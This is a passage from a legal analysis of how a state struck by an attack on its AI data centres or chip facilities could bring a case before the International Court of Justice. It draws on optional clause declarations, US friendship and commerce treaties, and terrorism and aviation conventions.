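The second dispute was about timing. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that, effective immediately, the US declaration would not apply to disputes with Central American states for two years. But in 1946 the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its declaration. It argued that it was only modifying the declaration, and that a modification required no notice. It also argued that Nicaragua could withdraw at once because its declaration had no notice period, so by reciprocity the United States could do the same towards Nicaragua.

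The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. Whatever the United States called the letter, it was meant to end part of the declaration temporarily, so the promise to give six months' notice applied. A state makes its declaration unilaterally, but other states are entitled to rely on it in good faith. Reciprocity applies to the scope of what each side has accepted, including its reservations, but not to the formal conditions for creating or ending a declaration. The judges also doubted that Nicaragua could have ended its own declaration immediately.

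On this reasoning, a respondent cannot rely on the notice period for withdrawing the claimant's acceptance. The rule requiring six months' notice before suing is different, because states write it as an exclusion of disputes they have not been notified of.

Spain's declaration explicitly includes the rule that the United States wanted the Court to infer. If Spain withdraws the declaration, the withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but sooner towards any state that has given itself a shorter notice period.

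The third obstacle was a reservation on multilateral treaties. The United States had excluded disputes arising under such a treaty unless "all parties to the treaty affected by the decision" were also parties to the case. Nicaragua relied on the UN Charter, and the United States said a ruling would affect El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, which were not parties to the case. Nicaragua answered that it was also suing under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and believe are legally binding. The Court agreed that the ban on force is part of customary law as well as the Charter, so the reservation could not block the whole case. It left the question of which states were "affected" to the merits stage. In 1986 it held that El Salvador was affected, so it set aside the Charter claims and decided the case under customary law.

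A claimant facing India's or Pakistan's treaty reservation could also try relying on customary law. That would not avoid the two states' military exclusions, which apply whatever the source of the rule.

Finally, the United States argued that judges should not deal with a conflict still under way. It said that the Charter leaves such situations to the Security Council, and that a court cannot supervise the fighting or establish facts that are still changing. It also argued that judicial scrutiny during a conflict could impair a state's right of self-defence.

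The judges unanimously held the claim admissible, including the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, who had voted against jurisdiction. They noted that the Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. The United States had brought seven cases in the 1950s over attacks on its own military aircraft. If wartime evidence was hard to get, the claimant would bear the consequences at the merits stage, because it has to prove its facts. The Court also refused to make Nicaragua wait for regional peace talks to end. The struck state can therefore file without waiting for a ceasefire or the end of mediation.

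Nicaragua never collected compensation after its victory on the merits, and it dropped the case in 1991.

### Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Yugoslavia signed a declaration on 25 April, deposited it the next day, and on 29 April sued ten NATO members, six of which had declarations of their own. It asked the Court to order an immediate end to the bombing.

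Yugoslavia's declaration covered only disputes arising after its signature about facts after its signature. Yugoslavia probably wanted to keep out claims about its own conduct in the wars of the 1990s. Belgium did not raise the point, but the International Court of Justice did so itself in *Legality of Use of Force (Yugoslavia v. Belgium)* (1999). Yugoslavia replied that every air raid created a new dispute, and pointed to raids on 28 April and in early May. The Court held that there was one dispute about the bombing as a whole, which had arisen by the time the Security Council debated it on 24 and 26 March. It refused the order by 12 votes to 4.

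The ruling was provisional, and the Court left open the possibility that Yugoslavia could later show that a distinct dispute had arisen. A single strike after a long ceasefire would be more likely to count as a distinct dispute than one more raid in a continuous campaign. But if a state was hit in March and copied Yugoslavia's wording into a declaration in June, the Court could easily treat a July strike as part of the March dispute, and the state would then lose its claim over both.

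Yugoslavia's case against Britain failed for a simpler reason. Britain's declaration excluded cases brought by a state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, and Yugoslavia had accepted it only three days before. Yugoslavia offered no argument on the point, according to the order in that case, *Legality of Use of Force* (International Court of Justice, 1999). Britain also argued that Yugoslavia had accepted jurisdiction only for this dispute, which Britain's declaration also excluded, but the Court did not need to decide that. Spain had the same twelve-month rule and had also excluded the court clause in the Genocide Convention, Yugoslavia's other basis for suing, so the International Court of Justice (1999) removed that case from its list immediately.

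Eight cases remained, and in December 2004 the Court dismissed them all on a ground it had avoided in 1999. It held that Yugoslavia had joined the UN as a new member only in November 2000, so when it filed the cases it was not a party to the Statute and had no access to the Court. The Court never gave a final ruling on the time limits.

### A shot-down aircraft and a missing dispute

On 10 August 1999 an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, killing all 16 people on board. Pakistan sued in September. India relied on its exclusion of disputes with current or former Commonwealth members, which covered Pakistan.

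Pakistan argued that the reservation was obsolete, that India had really aimed it at Pakistan, and that the Statute did not permit it. In *Aerial Incident of 10 August 1999* (2000), the Court replied that states may limit their declarations as they choose and that India's reasons made no difference. It held by 14 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction. The case took nine months, and the judges never considered who was at fault. The same wording would still stop Pakistan from suing India over an attack on a data centre.

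The Marshall Islands lost because the Court found that it had no dispute with the states it sued. The country, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, filed cases in April 2014 accusing nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. The cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead because those states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. In 2016 the Court held that this statement was too general to establish a dispute. A dispute exists only if, before the claimant files, the respondent knew or could not have been unaware that the claimant positively opposed its view. The vote was 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British case, which was decided by the president's casting vote.

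Many of the dissenters thought the majority too formal, since the two sides plainly disagreed by the time they were arguing in court. But a struck state can easily avoid the problem by sending the attacking government a note that describes the strike, blames that government and calls the strike unlawful. An accusation in the Security Council may also be enough, as it was when the Court dated Yugoslavia's dispute with NATO. The note matters most after covert sabotage, when the accused government could otherwise say it didn't know it was being blamed. The accused government doesn't have to reply for a dispute to exist. In 2022, in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, the Court treated a month's silence after such a note as evidence of a dispute.

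### Accepting jurisdiction the day after a strike

Suppose a missile destroys a data centre on 1 March 2027, and the struck state, a UN member outside the Commonwealth, deposits its first declaration on 2 March. The declaration would need to cover disputes and facts from before the deposit, which Yugoslavia's did not. It should also leave out any military exclusion, because the attacking state could invoke that exclusion.

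How soon a state could sue would depend on the attacking state's declaration. The table shows how four declarations from the Dutch Treaty Database would apply. They are examples of wording, and nothing suggests that these countries plan such an attack.

| If the attacking state were | Earliest filing date | What it could do first |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2 March 2027 | Very little, since it would probably have to give reasonable notice of withdrawal |
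| Australia | 2 March 2028 | Withdraw during the year, probably with reasonable notice |
| Canada | 2 March 2028, if the struck state gives written notice by 2 September 2027 | Add a military exclusion at any time, with immediate effect |
| Poland | 2 March 2028, if the struck state gives written notice by 2 September 2027 | Withdraw or amend by early September 2027, to take effect six months later |

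The Marshall Islands timed its cases in this way, filing a year to the day after it deposited its declaration.

Poland's six-month delay protects an established claimant much better than a newcomer, because the established claimant can sue after six months, while the newcomer has to wait a full year. A newcomer also cannot keep its plans quiet, because the UN Secretary-General sends every new declaration to all parties to the Statute. Poland would have about six months to notice the deposit, guess the reason and give notice in time.

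### Changing a declaration before a strike

Suppose the attacking state has a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction and plans a strike for 1 May 2027. The struck state accepted jurisdiction long ago. On 30 April the attacking government notifies the UN that it excludes all disputes about military and security operations.

If the attacking state had reserved the right to amend its declaration with immediate effect, as Botswana and Canada have, the exclusion would be in force before the strike, and a claim filed on 2 May would fail. The state might not even need to amend its declaration beforehand. If it struck on 1 May and sent the notification on 2 May, it would still defeat a claim filed on 3 May, provided that the new exclusion covered past events. A state struck by such an opponent should send its protest and file its application within hours.

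Under Bulgaria's terms, a change notified on 30 April would not take effect until 30 October, so the struck state would have almost six months to file. For the change to apply by 1 May, the attacking government would have to give notice by about 1 November 2026. Other governments and the press could then ask why it suddenly wanted to avoid claims about military operations.

If the declaration has no rule on timing, as with the Dutch and Belgian texts, the struck state should still file at once. A claim filed on 3 May would probably establish jurisdiction, because the Court held in Nicaragua's case that three days was not reasonable notice. By August, jurisdiction would be much less certain.

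### Is immediate withdrawal valid?

The argument for letting a state accept jurisdiction on terms that allow it to leave at once is that it need not accept jurisdiction at all. When Portugal sued India in 1955, India challenged a condition in Portugal's acceptance that let Portugal exclude any category of dispute with immediate effect. India said other states could not know what Portugal had accepted. The Court upheld the condition in 1957 because Portugal could not use it to escape a case already filed, and because the uncertainty was no worse than under a declaration that a state could end simply by giving notice.

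Opponents answer that a promise to go to court has little value if a government can cancel it just before an attack. They can cite the Court's emphasis on good faith in Nicaragua's case and its 1998 judgment in *Cameroon v. Nigeria*. There the Court held that a new declaration takes effect on the day it is deposited, but that withdrawing one requires reasonable notice because it deprives other states of an existing right to sue.

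But in both cases the Court was discussing declarations without an express right of immediate withdrawal. Where a state has expressly reserved that right, the 1957 decision is the closer precedent, and a claimant would have to persuade the judges that a change made to shield a planned attack is an abuse. That would be hard after *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1998), in which the Court gave effect to the exclusion Canada had added to shield its fishing measures, without first asking whether those measures were lawful.

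It is unclear how much notice a state must give to withdraw a declaration that does not mention withdrawal. Judge Robert Jennings, who voted against jurisdiction under the optional clause in Nicaragua's case, thought recent practice allowed states to withdraw or change any declaration immediately, provided they did so before a claimant filed. The majority compared declarations to treaties, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally requires twelve months' notice to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The majority did not adopt that notice period or any other.

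Colombia withdrew its acceptance in 2001, a day before Nicaragua sued it. Nicaragua argued that Colombia had to give reasonable notice, and Colombia said its withdrawal had taken effect at once. In 2007 the Court found that it had jurisdiction under a regional treaty and did not decide whether notice was required.

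## Friendship and commerce treaties

The United States withdrew its advance acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it, but some governments can still sue it there under commercial treaties, which have titles such as "treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation" or "treaty of amity". American diplomats negotiated most of these in the two decades after the Second World War to secure rights for each country's traders and investors in the other. Most contain a compromissory clause that sends any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application" to the ICJ if diplomacy has not settled it.

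The State Department did not expect states to use this clause to bring cases about war. It described the clause as limited to disputes on familiar subjects that arise directly from the treaty concerned. But Nicaragua relied on one of these treaties in its 1984 case over armed attacks, and Iran relied on another in 1992 after the US Navy wrecked its oil platforms.

### How Iran fitted a naval attack into a trade treaty

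On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit a US-flagged tanker near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran, and on 19 October its warships attacked two Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. On 18 April 1988, four days after a US warship struck a mine, the US Navy attacked two more offshore complexes. Both times the United States told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. Iran sued under the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which the two countries had signed when they were on good terms. Neither government had mentioned the treaty at the time of the attacks.

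In *Oil Platforms*, the United States objected that a commercial and consular treaty did not apply to combat. The International Court of Justice (1996) rejected the objection by 14 votes to 2. It reasoned that an act that breaks a treaty obligation is unlawful whatever means the state uses, so a government can violate a trade right with naval gunfire as well as with an administrative decision.

Iran still had to show which rights the attacks could have violated. The Court said it could not just accept one side's word that the dispute was about the treaty, and had to ascertain whether the violations Iran pleaded "do or do not fall within the provisions of the Treaty". Iran did not yet have to prove that the attacks had reduced its exports, only that they were "capable of having such an effect". Lawyers often put the test in similar terms, saying that the acts complained of must be capable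 of falling within the treaty's provisions. Judge Rosalyn Higgins suggested in a separate opinion that judges should assume for the moment that the claimant's facts are true and ask whether they could amount to a breach.

Iran relied on three articles. Article I declares "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries, and Iran argued that every unlawful use of force therefore breached the treaty. If the Court had agreed, almost any bombing could have come before it under a friendship treaty. But the Court held that Article I only sets an objective that helps in interpreting the other articles, since the treaty as a whole regulates trade, investment and consular relations. It contrasted the treaty with friendship treaties that contain more specific commitments, such as an express reference to provisions of the UN Charter. A state struck by a country with which it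 has a treaty of that kind would have a better argument than Iran had.

Article IV requires each country to give the other's nationals and companies "fair and equitable treatment". The United States said this covered only Iranians who had come into American territory. The Court found no such geographical limit in the relevant paragraph, but held that the paragraph concerns how a state treats people and companies in their private or professional activities, and so did not cover the attacks on the platforms.

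The Court found jurisdiction only under Article X, which guarantees "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two countries' territories. The United States argued that "commerce" meant only shipping, or only the act of sale. The Court read the word more broadly, to include "the ancillary activities integrally related to commerce". The platforms sent oil through undersea pipes to an export terminal, so their destruction could have affected Iran's foreign trade. Iran could proceed to the merits, but its case would be about oil exports rather than the use of force in general.

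The condition about diplomacy proved easy to meet. When Iran complained that the United States had brought a counter-claim without negotiating first, the International Court of Justice held that it was enough that diplomacy had not resolved the dispute. A claimant under one of these commerce treaties therefore does not face the negotiation requirement that ended Georgia's case against Russia.

### Why Iran lost on the merits

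In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the Court ruled by 14 votes to 2 that the attacks were not justified as security measures but had not violated the treaty's guarantee of free commerce. Iran, which had sued 11 years earlier, therefore received no compensation.

The United States failed to prove its claim of self-defence. The judges found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile at the tanker. The Court's summary, *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), describes the evidence that Iran had laid the mine as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Even if Iran had been responsible for both attacks, the Court was not satisfied that attacking the platforms was a necessary response. The Navy had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity" that was not in its original plan.

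On commerce, the United States argued that the platforms were really military posts. The Court found that the limited military presence on them did not remove their protection. The United States also pointed out that it had destroyed no oil, and that the crude still needed processing on land before it was safe to export. The Court held that a state that destroys another state's means of producing and transporting export goods in principle interferes with the freedom of international commerce.

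The treaty protects only commerce between the territories of Iran and the United States. The platforms attacked in October 1987 were not producing oil because Iraq had already bombed them. Iran said that repairs were almost complete and that production would have resumed around 24 October. On 29 October, President Reagan banned imports of Iranian oil. The Court was not convinced that any oil from those platforms would have reached the United States in the few days before the ban, and said that harming the potential for future commerce is not necessarily the same as harming freedom of commerce. By the time of the April 1988 attacks, the ban had stopped all direct trade in crude.

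Iran replied that its oil was still reaching America indirectly. European refineries bought Iranian crude and sold products to American customers, which the ban expressly permitted. The Court accepted this but treated it as two separate trades, one between Iran and the refinery and one between the refinery and the American buyer. Once Iran had sold the crude, it had no continuing financial interest in it or legal responsibility for it. The same territorial limit also defeated the US counter-claim over Iranian attacks on shipping. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh, one of the two dissenters, thought the majority had read freedom of commerce too narrowly.

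### Nicaragua's claim under its 1956 treaty

Nicaragua had done better with a very similar treaty, its 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States, which it relied on in addition to the optional clause. The United States objected that Nicaragua had never raised the treaty in negotiations. In 1984 the Court held that a state can rely on a treaty without having named it in negotiations, and accepted the 1956 treaty as a basis of jurisdiction separate from the disputed declaration of 1929.

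In June 1986 the International Court of Justice decided by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had breached the treaty's article on commerce and navigation by attacking Nicaraguan territory and by declaring a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. The Court also found that the United States had undermined the treaty's object and purpose. Iran first made a similar claim but dropped it and relied only on specific articles.

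Nicaragua had two advantages over Iran. Ships were using Nicaragua's harbours when the United States mined them, so there was trade to interrupt. Nicaragua also asked the Court to rule on the embargo itself. Iran called the 1987 import ban unlawful but never made this a formal part of its claim, so the Court considered only the ban's practical effect, which was that the trade had ended.

### Would a data centre's sales count as commerce?

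No court has applied one of these treaties to a data centre, so any view of how they would apply is an inference from judgments about oil and financial assets. A hypothetical case is an attack by American saboteurs that wrecks a data centre near Tokyo that rents computing power to companies in California. Nothing suggests this is likely, but the example is useful for examining the treaty wording because Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States has the same guarantee of free commerce between the two territories as the Iranian treaty had.

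Japan would have to show that selling computing power is commerce even though only data crosses the border. The best authority for this is *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), a case about American laws and court rulings that took the property of Iranian companies to pay victims of terrorism. The Court rejected the American argument that the treaty between the two countries covered only trade in goods, and said that trade in intangible assets also counts. It noted that Iranian companies had provided services to American ones, and it treated the seizure of debts in the telecommunications and credit card sectors as clear interference with commerce. Renting out processors, or charging for answers from an AI model, looks like the same kind of trade.

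Japan would find it harder to prove that this building served customers in the United States. A cloud company may spread one customer's work across several sites and move it within seconds if a site fails. The United States could then argue that commerce continued without interruption. Japan would want contracts, invoices and traffic logs showing what the site was doing when the saboteurs struck and which American customers lost service. Evidence that a customer's data existed only there would be especially useful.

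The parties would also argue about intermediaries. A Californian company might buy its computing from an American subsidiary or reseller, which in turn buys capacity from the operator in Japan. The United States would compare this with Iranian crude passing through a European refinery. But the Court said in 2023 that its ruling on oil had not excluded all trade through intermediaries, and that financial transactions often involve several. Cloud computing is arguably closer to banking than to oil, because the operator in Japan has to keep the machines running for as long as the customer uses them, whereas Iran had no further role after selling a cargo.

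A data centre that only trains models is a harder case. Japan could point out that the Court regarded the platforms' crude as destined for export even though it was not yet ready for export. A half-trained model would be the equivalent, particularly if the developer already sold an earlier version to Americans. If the developer had no American customers yet, its lost sales would look more like the future commerce that the Court declined to protect. A site under construction or shut down for repairs would have the same problem.

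A chip factory that ships processors to the attacking state would be the easiest AI facility to bring within the treaty, because it produces goods for export. A power station that supplies only that factory might also qualify, since the Court's 2003 reasoning extends to the means "ancillary or pertaining to" production.

The struck state could not make a claim under this article for computing sold only at home or to third countries, however great the damage. The compensation for a building that served many markets is also unclear, because the Court never had to decide whether a claimant recovers the full cost of repairs or only a share that matches the trade between the two territories.

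### Trade that sanctions or export controls have already stopped

A government hostile enough to attack another country's data centres may already have banned its own companies from using them. After *Oil Platforms*, such a ban could defeat the claim, because there would be no commerce left for the attack to interrupt. Who stopped the trade matters, and so does whether any of it continued.

If the attacking state imposed the ban, the struck state should challenge it in the same case, as Nicaragua did. In *Certain Iranian Assets* the Court found that a US order freezing Iranian assets was, by its own terms, an obstacle to transactions that the treaty protected. A claimant that wins on the ban can at least obtain a finding that the attacking state violated its freedom of commerce. It is uncertain whether this would also help its claim over the bombing. The claimant would argue that the attacking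 state cannot rely on its own unlawful ban to show that there was no trade. Iran suggested this in 2003, but the Court did not rule on it because Iran had not formally put the ban in issue.

The struck state would have a weaker claim if its own export controls had already ended the trade. If it had forbidden its cloud companies to serve customers in the attacking state, it could hardly argue that the strike interfered with sales to those customers.

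Partial restrictions would weaken the claim less. Trade between Iran and the United States had shrunk over the years before the 2023 case, but the Court found that commercial relations were still active, and that was enough. If export controls covered only the most powerful chips or models and the data centre was still selling other services across the border, the claimant could rely on those sales. It would need evidence of actual business, since the Court asks for "an actual impediment" to commerce, and an unused legal right to trade would probably not be sufficient.

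A ban imposed after the attack should matter less. Reagan's ban came ten days after the first attack and counted against Iran because the platforms were idle in the meantime. If a data centre was serving customers in the attacking state when it was hit, the attack would already have interfered with that trade, although a later ban might reduce the compensation.

### The essential security exception

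These treaties usually allow each side to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". A government that had bombed a data centre would almost certainly rely on this exception, and might argue that it took the whole dispute outside the Court's jurisdiction.

The Court treats the exception as a defence on the merits. It did so in Nicaragua's case, and in 1996 it saw no reason to change its view for the Iranian treaty, which did not expressly remove any subject from its jurisdiction. The exception could excuse an act that would otherwise breach the treaty, and deciding whether it did was part of applying the treaty.

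After reimposing sanctions on Iran in 2018, the United States stopped arguing that the exception limited the Court's jurisdiction and instead asked for an early ruling on it, saying this would be fairer and more efficient than a full trial. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the Court refused. To apply the exception, it would have to examine whether the security interests existed and whether the measures were reasonable and necessary, which it could do only at the merits stage. An attacking state therefore cannot normally use a clause like this to end the case before it has to defend its strike.

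Governments could instead exclude security measures from the court clause, so that a claim about them would fail at the start. They could also let each party judge its own security needs. A convention between France and Djibouti allowed a state to refuse legal assistance if it "considers" that helping would harm its security, and the Court held that this wording gave the state very considerable discretion. The Iranian and Nicaraguan treaties had no such wording, so the judges could decide whether a measure was necessary.

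The respondent has to persuade the judges that its actions were necessary for its security, and the United States failed to do so in all three judgments that reached the question. In 1986 the Court held that mining harbours and attacking ports and oil installations could not possibly count as necessary, and it was not convinced that the embargo was necessary either. In 2023 it noted that the order freezing Iranian assets cited the practices of Iranian banks as its reason and did not mention security. The reasons a government gives at the time of an operation may therefore limit what its lawyers can argue years later.

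The exception also unexpectedly helped Iran, by bringing the rules on self-defence into the case. The treaty gave the Court no power to rule separately on whether the attacks broke the UN Charter, and the United States argued that the judges should test its conduct only against the words of the exception. But the Court held that two countries which had promised each other peace and friendship could not have meant the exception to cover an unlawful use of force. It therefore applied the rules on self-defence to interpret the treaty. Higgins and another judge, Thomas Buergenthal, criticised the majority for taking up self-defence when Iran was going to lose on commerce anyway. They had a point, since the United States had agreed only to let the Court decide disputes about the treaty. The majority answered that the United States had itself invoked the exception, and that treaty interpretation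 has to take account of other relevant law.

Under this reading, a state would struggle to justify sabotage meant to stop a rival from winning the race for advanced AI. If the sabotage was a use of force, the state would have to show that it was defending itself against an armed attack, and a rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack. If the sabotage was too minor to be a use of force, the state would still have to prove that it was necessary, but this would be easier to argue.

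An attacking state could avoid this examination by arguing only that no protected commerce existed, without relying on the exception. If that argument succeeded, the Court would have no reason to judge the use of force.

### The US treaties still in force

The table lists nine treaties that matter for AI and have an ICJ clause. All nine appear to remain in force, but either side can end a treaty with one year's notice, so a claimant would need to check that neither side had given notice recently.

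| Treaty partner | Signed | In force | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (treaty with the Republic of China) | 1946 | 1948 | Makes most of the world's advanced AI chips |
| Ireland | 1950 | 1950 | Large cluster of American-owned data centres |
| Israel | 1951 | 1954 | Chip design and data centres |
| Denmark | 1951 | 1961 | Data centres |
| Japan | 1953 | 1953 | Chip materials and machinery, data centres |
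| Germany | 1954 | 1956 | Data centres, optics for chip-making machines |
| Netherlands | 1956 | 1957 | ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines |
| South Korea | 1956 | 1957 | Memory chips for AI processors |
| Oman | 1958 | 1960 | Undersea cable landings |

The United States has similar treaties with some other countries, including Italy and Greece, but not with China or Russia. The People's Republic does not accept the 1946 treaty, and the United States applies it only to Taiwan, under a 1979 law that kept earlier agreements with the island in effect. The treaty's court clause is probably useless, because Taiwan is not a party to the ICJ's Statute.

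Iran no longer has a friendship and commerce treaty with the United States. On 3 October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran. The United States gave notice the same day that it was ending the Treaty of Amity, and the treaty ended a year later. Iran therefore cannot use it to sue over the reported bombing of data centres in Tehran in March 2026. Its complaint to the Iran-US Claims Tribunal is based on a different agreement, the Algiers Accords of 1981.

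Most of the remaining partners are American allies, so the treaties mainly connect countries that are unlikely to bomb each other. Iran was also an American ally when it signed its treaty in 1955. If relations with one of these countries did break down, the treaty would help the claimant because it has no twelve-month bar on new claimants and doesn't require six months' notice before suing. Germany's optional clause declaration excludes military deployments, but that exclusion would not apply because the treaty is a separate consent to the court's jurisdiction.

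The year's notice required to end the treaty also gives the struck state time to file a case. A government that wanted to withdraw before a strike would have to give notice a year in advance or risk a claim. The struck state should still file before the treaty expires, because the court clause expires with it. As with the optional clause, a case already filed survives. The Court continued with both of Iran's pending cases after the treaty ended in October 2019. In 2023 it refused to order the United States to cease its violations, because the obligations no longer existed, but it could still award compensation for the earlier breaches.

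A state could also use the treaties against the country that hosts a data centre. The Iranian treaty required each side to give "the most constant protection and security" to property belonging to the other's nationals and companies. The Court explained in *Certain Iranian Assets* that a host must take reasonable care to protect such property from physical harm within its territory, including harm by third parties. If a treaty partner ignored warnings and a drone then hit an American-owned data centre on its soil, the United States could argue that the partner had broken this duty. A host that had made a reasonable effort to defend the site would not be liable just because a missile got through. The Iranian treaty also covered "interests in property". A similar phrase in another treaty might cover an American parent company's stake in a local subsidiary, which would otherwise be difficult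 to claim for under *Barcelona Traction*.

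## Multilateral conventions and regional pacts with a court clause

A state that has no friendship treaty with its attacker can look for a multilateral convention that both have joined. Many conventions against terrorism and other crimes have a clause that lets one party take another to the ICJ. But most let parties opt out of the clause, and several of the powers most likely to be involved in a strike on an AI facility have done so.

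These conventions also cover narrow subjects. Most oblige governments to make certain acts crimes, to prosecute or extradite suspects, and to help each other investigate. Their drafters were thinking mainly of private criminals, so a claimant has to show that a government broke one of these duties. Proving that it bombed a building does not by itself establish a breach.

### Terrorist bombings

The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention has 170 parties, and its definition of the crime covers many attacks on data centres. The text, reproduced in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (2006), applies to anyone who unlawfully detonates an explosive against an "infrastructure facility", intending destruction that is likely to cause major economic loss. The attacker need not intend to hurt anyone. An infrastructure facility can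 be privately owned, but it must serve the public, for example by supplying water, power or communications. A public power station certainly qualifies, and a cloud site that runs payment systems and taxi apps probably does, but a closed site where one company trains its own models might not.

The weapon must be an explosive or incendiary device, or one that releases toxins, biological agents or radiation. The convention therefore does not cover malware that ruins the machines by shutting off their cooling.

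The main obstacle is Article 19, which excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict and the official duties of a state's military forces, to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. An air raid on a data centre would almost always fall under one of these exclusions. Sabotage by a civilian intelligence agency might not, because "military forces" means the armed forces and people under their formal command. Some governments read the exclusion more widely. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, Germany counts police forces as military forces, and the United States also excludes civilians who direct military operations. Cuba, by contrast, holds that the convention fully applies when one state's armed forces act against another state outside an armed conflict.

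Even if a civilian agency planted the bomb, the convention probably does not forbid a state to carry out a bombing itself. The ICJ has not ruled on this, but it has interpreted a similar convention on the financing of terrorism, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia in 2017 over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In 2019 the Court held that the financing convention does not cover financing by a state, but does require states to act against anyone who finances terrorism, including officials. In January 2024 it found that Russia had breached that convention only by failing to investigate suspected financiers, and it awarded no compensation. A struck state could likewise argue that the attacking state failed to stop preparations on its territory or to prosecute the saboteurs, but even if it won, it might recover nothing for the building.

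Before filing, the claimant must try to negotiate for a reasonable time and then request arbitration. If the two sides have not agreed within six months of the request on how to organise the arbitration, either can take the dispute to the ICJ.

### A facility with its own reactor

Some technology companies plan to power AI data centres with nuclear reactors. An attack that damaged one could bring in two more conventions.

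The 1980 convention on the protection of nuclear material deals mainly with theft and misuse. A 2005 amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and added a crime of sabotage, which requires an intention to cause serious injury or substantial damage through radiation, or knowledge that this is likely. An attacker that destroyed an AI facility's computer halls and power lines but left the reactor intact would probably not have committed this crime.

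The Amendment excludes military activities in almost the same words as the Terrorist Bombings Convention. It adds that nothing in the convention authorises force against peaceful nuclear facilities, according to a copy published by Inatsisartut, Greenland's parliament. An attacker therefore cannot cite the convention as permission, but the provision does not create a separate ban on attacks.

The procedure is faster than the one under the Terrorist Bombings Convention. If consultations fail, either side can choose arbitration or take the dispute to the ICJ without a six-month wait.

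The table shows which governments have accepted the court clauses of these two conventions. The nuclear column is based on a list of declarations from January 2022 (*Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*) and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

| State | Terrorist bombings | Nuclear material and facilities |
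|---|---|---|
| United States | Opted out | Accepts, except for disputes about the 2005 Amendment |
| China | Opted out | Opted out |
| Russia | Accepts | Accepts (withdrew its opt-out in 2007) |
| India | Opted out | Opted out |
| Israel | Opted out | Opted out |
| Iran | Not a party | Apparently not a party |
| UAE | Opted out | Accepts |
| Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar | Opted out | Opted out |
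| Oman | Not a party | Opted out |

A newer list, the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the suppression of terrorist bombings*, still did not include Iran or Oman in August 2026.

A state that opts out of a court clause also cannot use it against others. Russia accepts the clause in the Terrorist Bombings Convention, so Germany or Japan could sue it under that convention, but the UAE could not because it has opted out. The UAE, which has a nuclear power plant at Barakah, has not opted out of the clause in the nuclear convention, and the UN Treaty Series shows that it accepted the Amendment in 2009. It could use that clause against Russia or Britain, but not against the United States over an attack on a reactor, because the American opt-out covers the Amendment.

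A separate 2005 convention deals with nuclear terrorism. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, it has 124 parties and covers planning, threatening or carrying out attacks on targets that include power plants and reactors (NTI). Damage to a reactor counts only if the attack releases radioactive material or risks releasing it. The convention has the same kind of military exclusion, and it requires negotiation, a request for arbitration and a six-month wait before a dispute can go to court. States can opt out of the court clause.

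### Aircraft and airspace

The 1971 Montreal Convention makes it a crime to destroy a civil aircraft in service. It also covers damage to air navigation facilities, if the damage is likely to endanger aircraft in flight. A data centre might count as such a facility if air traffic controllers depended on its systems. The convention could also apply if a missile aimed at a data centre hit an airliner.

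Unlike the newer terrorism conventions, the Montreal Convention has no general exclusion for the activities of armed forces. It binds Iran, whose Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain sued Iran at the ICJ under this convention in July 2023, accusing it of failing to prevent the attack and to properly prosecute those responsible. China has opted out of the convention's court clause.

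Before going to court, a claimant must try to negotiate, request arbitration and normally wait six months. The Congo relied on the Montreal Convention against Rwanda over an airliner shot down at Kindu in 1998. It failed partly because it had not shown that it had tried to negotiate or had proposed arbitration.

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, covers more of the relevant governments. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, Iran and all six Gulf monarchies are parties, and none of them can opt out of its dispute procedure. Under Article 84, a state that cannot settle a dispute by negotiation may take it to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The Council is an elected group of governments, and members cannot vote on disputes to which they are parties. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ or,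 if both sides agree, to an arbitral tribunal.

Australia and the Netherlands used this procedure over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. They started proceedings in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). It found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". The French Foreign Ministry's *ICAO Council vote on the downing of flight MH17* (2025) notes that the Council had never gone so far in such a case.

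The Council's full decision is dated 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September, according to the American Society of International Law. Under the convention, such an appeal suspends the decision until the Court rules. Russia contests the Council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, findings of fact and procedure (AP (2025)).

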